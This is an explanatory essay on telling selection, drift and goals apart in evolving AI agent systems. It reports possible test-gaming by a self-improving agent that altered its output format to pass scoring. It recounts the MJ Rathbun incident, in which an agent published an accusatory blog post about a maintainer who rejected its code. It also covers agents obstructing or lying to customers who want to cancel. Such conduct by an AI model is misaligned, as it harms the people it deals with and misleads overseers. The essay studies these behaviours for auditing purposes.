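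It is uncertain whether the agent intended to defeat the check. The agent could not see the scoring functions, and a comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so it might have been ordinary tidying. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the scoring functions, which suggests that some of them were trying to raise their scores.

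### Successors

In the original system, people wrote the procedure that proposed improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code that an agent can edit. In five runs of each method, the median accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71%, although part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format. Without an archive, the median stayed at 0%. Some agents also added lasting memory and tracking of their own performance to the procedure, which helped them improve agents in a different field.

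A new way of proposing improvements may spread only because it is inherited along with other traits that selection favors, like the evolving requests in Promptbreeder. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) selects more directly for agents that produce good offspring. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it rates an agent by how well the agent and all its descendants perform.

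Other successors change what an auditor would have to record. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a judge compare agents in pairs and chooses parents by the resulting ranking. It also describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combines material from different branches, so a new agent can have several parents and its lineage is harder to trace. Another system it describes, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves both the agents and a reviewer that helps score them. Part of the selection criterion therefore changes during the run, and a record that a trait "scored well" means little unless it includes which reviewer scored it.

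### The MJ Rathbun incident

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports that Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the request, and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh traced the agent's public activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and found that it had published the 1,100-word post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work.

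The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that stores an agent's configuration in a folder of text files. One of them, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's persona, tone and limits, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and published its SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and ended with a note to the agent that the file was "yours to evolve".

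The operator said they had neither requested the post nor read it beforehand, and that they usually sent the agent replies of five to ten words. They did not know when those two headings had entered the file or changed. The Shamblog sets out the possible explanations, with Shambaugh's odds:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, and the operator had written a combative file | 75%, together with the next row | Spelling mistakes and a human voice in several lines; the operator has a reason to play down their part |
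| The agent acted alone, and its own edits had made the file combative | 75%, together with the row above | The standard file invites editing; many lines read like AI writing; the operator can't date key lines |
| The operator directed or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout, and left the agent running for six days afterwards |
| A person pretended to be an AI agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before; people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

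Shambaugh doesn't divide the 75% between the first two rows. He thinks the truth is probably a mix of the two, with the operator supplying several lines and the agent adding or editing others. So his odds support the view that the agent wrote the post without instructions, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is that the agent made *itself* combative.

Even if it did, selection need not have been involved. Shambaugh describes the self-editing explanation as a random walk, steered by the file's starting text and where the agent spent time. A random walk in one file is drift, but if the model tends to make personas bolder, or if the agent absorbed a tone from Moltbook, the change is biased variation. "Don't stand down" might have stayed in the file for weeks only because nothing deleted it.

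Selection would be part of the explanation if the agent had kept some edits because they succeeded and dropped others because they failed. For example, it might have tried both a polite and a stubborn way of answering maintainers, noticed that stubbornness got more code accepted, and deleted the polite instruction. Nothing published so far shows that it chose edits this way. An edit history could settle the question only if it included the rejected edits and their results.

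The case's fame isn't evidence of selection, either. Suppose 10,000 people run agents that edit their own files, and each file has a one in 10,000 chance of drifting into something this combative. We should expect about one such agent, and we would hear about that one.

The attack could have come from a goal or from a habit of writing up every dispute. Its timing suggests a goal, since it came after a maintainer had blocked the direct route to getting the code accepted. But the operator had also told the agent to blog frequently about its work, and the file contained an instruction to push back, so a habit would explain the post equally well. A single episode isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, though repeated tests with blocked routes could be. The agent later apologised and made no further attacks.

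Some researchers already treat the self-editing explanation as established. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could not edit their own SOUL.md, and cites Shambaugh as having documented the personality drift that this was meant to prevent, though he had offered it only as one possibility. The precaution is still reasonable, because such drift would be easy to miss. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another agent system, points out that a code reviewer whose file had drifted would still be called "code-reviewer", and that the system's developers have no way to detect the change. Saving a dated copy of the file after every edit would at least show when a line like "Don't stand down" first appeared.

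## The judgement in order, on one worked case

This section uses a fictional marketplace with invented figures. The marketplace runs 200 customer-service configurations, all on one language model, for shops that sell subscriptions. Each configuration serves an equal, random share of the customers. At the end of every month, the marketplace counts each configuration's renewals, meaning its customers who are still subscribed, and drops the 40 configurations with the fewest. A second model, which is given only the prompts, rewrites the prompt of each of the 40 configurations with the most renewals once, and these new versions replace the dropped configurations.

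In January, 8 configurations (4%) obstruct customers who ask to cancel. After twelve rounds, 62 (31%) do. The marketplace also runs a neutral control, which rewrites configurations in the same way but chooses at random which ones to drop and copy. The control doesn't use renewals, so it needs no customers and the marketplace can run it twenty times. In the control, the share of configurations that obstruct starts at 4% and ends at 7% on average, and at 15% in the highest run.

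| Question | Records needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Was there selection? | Every prompt, including dropped ones, with its parent, its renewals and its behaviour in test conversations | Obstruction among copied and dropped configurations, and in the neutral control |
| Was obstruction itself selected? | Other traits that go with it, such as reply length | Renewals after changing one trait at a time |
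| Is it a goal? | Copies of the configurations and the model that still run | What agents do after someone closes the usual route |
| Did anyone intend it? | Dated notes of who saw what, and what they did about it | What people knew before each round of copying |

### Was there selection?

The marketplace first has to measure obstruction, and it should use what the agents write, because agents may not do what their prompts say. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt told it not to be overly agreeable. The agent still validated the user in 51.7% of its turns, though it kept to a two-sentence limit in 72% of its replies. So each month, simulated customers ask every configuration to cancel a subscription in twenty separate conversations. The marketplace counts a configuration as obstructive if it fails to act on a clear request in at least half of them.

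If a language model does the counting, people should check a sample of its decisions. Errors matter most when the trait is rare. A model that wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless configurations would raise January's count from 8 to about 14.

Because a dropped configuration leaves nothing and a copied one leaves two (itself and its copy), the selection term of the Price equation is the number of obstructive configurations copied, minus the number dropped, divided by 200. Over the year, 96 were copied and 38 were dropped. The difference of 58 gives a selection term of 29 percentage points. Luck alone would typically move the difference by about 10 configurations in either direction.

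Rewriting accounts for the rest of the change. Of the 96 copies with an obstructive parent, 84 were also obstructive, compared with 8 of the other 384, so obstruction is strongly heritable. Rewriting removed it 12 times and introduced it 8 times, a net loss of 2 points. Selection and rewriting together give the observed rise of 27 points.

In the control, rewriting *raised* obstruction by 3 points, because few parents were obstructive and so few copies could lose the behaviour. Subtracting the control's final share from the marketplace's gives an estimate of 24 points for selection instead of 29. The estimates differ because the rewriting model was given different prompts, but both are far too large to be explained by drift or the rewriting model's tendencies.

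Obstructive configurations almost certainly spread by selection in this marketplace in this year. It is much less certain that another marketplace with the same rule would have the same result, because this is only one run.

### Was it obstruction or longer replies?

Obstructive agents also write longer replies, so customers might be staying because they like the detail. The year's logs are evidence against this. Among configurations that did not obstruct, reply length made no visible difference to which were copied. Those with long replies appear 66 times in the copied groups and 76 times in the dropped groups, and those with short replies appear 318 and 366 times, which is almost the same ratio.

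An experiment can test this more directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a similar method on reward models, which score answers during training. To separate length from correctness, the researchers had a model make correct answers to school mathematics problems wordier without making them wrong. The marketplace can make four versions of each obstructive prompt and assign 5,000 customers at random to each kind of version:

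| Customers still subscribed after a month | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels on request | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Agent obstructs | 93.1% | 93.2% |

Obstruction adds about 3 points to renewals. Long replies add 0.15, which is well within the range of chance. (The marketplace should start from prompts that already obstruct and remove the obstruction from some of them. Adding it to harmless ones would be hard to defend to the customers.)

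Changing the length of replies may also change other behaviour. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers while training a small model. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Editing a prompt is a milder intervention than training, but the marketplace should still check that its four versions match in accuracy and tone.

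These figures suggest that selection favoured obstruction itself and that the longer replies were a by-product. We can be fairly sure of this but not certain, because the experiment used customers from after the year in question and some unmeasured trait could have disappeared along with the obstruction. On both Millikan's and Garson's theories, obstruction now has the function of keeping customers subscribed when they have asked to leave.

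### Is it a goal?

The marketplace now moves cancellation to a button on the customer's account page. The button cancels immediately, and the agents can't disable it. Testers first list what will count as another way of keeping a customer from cancelling, such as directing them to the wrong page, inventing a fee or repeating an offer after a refusal. Then they pose as customers and ask 60 of the obstructive agents how to cancel. They also hold 60 conversations with the same model under a neutral prompt, and in 2 of these the agent does something on the list.

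An agent may send a customer to the wrong page because it doesn't know where the button is. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this by asking each agent a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, and scoring only the agents that answer correctly. The testers can also ask each agent, outside the conversation, how a customer cancels.

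Suppose 3 of the 60 agents find another way to hold the customer. That is too close to the 2 under the neutral prompt to mean anything. Language-model agents sometimes do pointless things that look purposeful. For example, the agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. The obstruction seems to have depended on the agents' control over cancelling, and without it they had nothing else to try. This supports the interpretation that selection produced a habit.

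To rule out a lack of ability, the testers should also ask these agents outright to keep the customer. If 50 of the 60 then find a way, they already had the ability and weren't using it, and the verdict of habit becomes fairly secure.

Now suppose 41 of the 60 agents keep the customer by a route they did not need in the marketplace, and each finds it within one conversation, before any new round of copying. This is evidence that they have a goal of keeping the customer. If the agents were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 56% and 79%. But they are related, so the testers should check that the 41 come from several lineages.

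The testers could also measure how hard the agents try. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that measures how long people keep trying to make words from a set of letters, even when the letters can't form any. The testers could similarly give the agents a customer who has firmly decided to leave, and measure how long they keep trying to change the customer's mind.

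The remaining rival explanation is that the prompts contain an explicit instruction, such as "Do whatever it takes to keep the subscriber." An agent that obeys this instruction will also look for new ways to keep the subscriber. It still pursues that outcome, so it still has a goal, but the instruction may change the answer about where the goal came from. If an engineer put the instruction in the template in January, somebody designed the goal. If it first appears in a rewrite in June, no engineer wrote it, and it may have spread because it brought renewals.

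Schulz and Scheuber (2026) argue in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a study must rule out each alternative explanation with a separate indicator. Here the indicator is a copy of the configuration with only the instruction line removed. If the number of agents pursuing the goal falls from 41 to 4, the goal came from the instruction. If 38 still pursue it, the goal must come from the rest of the prompt or from the model's training.

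The instruction needn't be this blunt. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, eighteen models acted as customer-service agents in disputes that included subscription cancellations. When told only that the company preferred a certain outcome, they lied to customers who were in the right in about 24% of cases on average. When told to lie, they did so in about 69%. Without any such incentive, no model with published figures lied in more than 2.1% of cases. With only the incentive, GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. The testers therefore need to look for any mention of the company's interests and test the same model that the marketplace used.

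### Did anyone intend it?

The evidence for the last question is a timeline:

| Month | Share that obstruct | What people knew and did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | Managers choose renewals as the criterion. Nobody has measured obstruction. | They intend the selection and the criterion |
| May | 8% | Support staff log complaints, but the team that approves the copies doesn't see them. | Unchanged |
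| September | 18% | The head of that team reads a report on obstruction and approves the next copies as usual. | The head knows about the obstruction and accepts it |
| October | 21% | An engineer proposes dropping obstructive configurations. The head refuses, writing that easy cancellation "would cost us renewals". | The head intends the obstruction |
| December | 31% | Copying continues. | Unchanged |

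Until September, the people approving copies were like Darwin's pointer owner, who changed a breed without meaning to. After reading the report, the head can no longer say that the next increase was unforeseen. Carrying on shows that the head accepted the obstruction, but not whether the head wanted it or just didn't want to interfere with a profitable process. The October note shows that the head wanted it, because it gives the obstruction as the reason for keeping those configurations.

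The head's intention can account for at most the last 10 of the 27 points, and perhaps for none of them, since the same rule would have kept raising obstruction even if the head had never read anything. The intention does explain why nobody stopped the rise. The rewriting model saw no renewal figures, so there is little reason to think it planned the rise. These conclusions depend on the records, and an email from March could show that the intention began half a year earlier.

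Real disputes over cancellation have involved similar evidence. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US Federal Trade Commission lawsuit over its Prime subscription. PBS reports that customers had to confirm on three pages that they wanted to cancel, a process the company called "Iliad" internally. According to the complaint, Amazon's leadership slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier. The law firm Willkie (2025) adds that employees allegedly asked for fixes and that executives allegedly held back because of the effect on profits. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company and its executives had always followed the law. People designed those pages, so this is not a case of an undesigned goal, but a rejected fix with a reason given is the same kind of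 evidence as the October note.

### Common errors

Four mistakes are easy to make with a case like this, and each has a sign that gives it away.

- Reading purpose into a by-product. Someone might say that the agents write long replies in order to wear customers down. The sign is that renewals stay the same when the replies get shorter and nothing else changes.
- Mistaking a model's habits for selection. The sign is that the trait rises about as much in the neutral control, or keeps appearing in copies whose parents lacked it. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a structure that had already appeared. Anyone who saw only the results might think that selection had settled on a good design. The rate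 of convergence varied with the model and the wording of the request, so a control has to use the marketplace's own.
- Crediting the market with the agent's goal. The sign is that the behaviour changes within a conversation. If 41 agents get round the button on the day it appears, it is wrong to say that "the market found a way", because the market hasn't yet dropped or copied anything in response.
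- Treating an intended criterion as an intended outcome. The sign is that the only document anyone can produce is January's decision to count renewals, and that nothing from before the rise mentions cancelling.

### Records to keep from the start

The marketplace's operators can't know in January that people will ask about cancellation in December, so they need records from which they can measure a trait nobody has thought of yet. The most useful records are probably full transcripts of the same test conversations, run with every configuration every month, starting before the first round of copying. The trait's starting rate is easy to neglect, but without it someone might have blamed self-revision for nearly all the false claims made by the bidding agents that Ying and colleagues studied.

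For each configuration, the marketplace should save the exact prompt, its parent, any memory files and tools, the month's renewals, and the date it was dropped. It should also save the request it sent to the rewriting model and the versions of both models. Pilgrim and colleagues published their code, evolved prompts and transcripts, so other people can check their lineages or look for traits they didn't measure.

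Saved prompts are of limited use without the model that ran them. While that model is still available, the marketplace can rerun January's 200 prompts in December. If 4% still obstruct, the change is in the prompts, but if 20% do, the model or the test has changed and the calculations above need redoing. A company that rents its model should run this check and the button test before the provider withdraws the model.

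The people who approve each round should record at the time what they knew and why they approved it, because a manager asked in December what they knew in May has a strong incentive to understate it.
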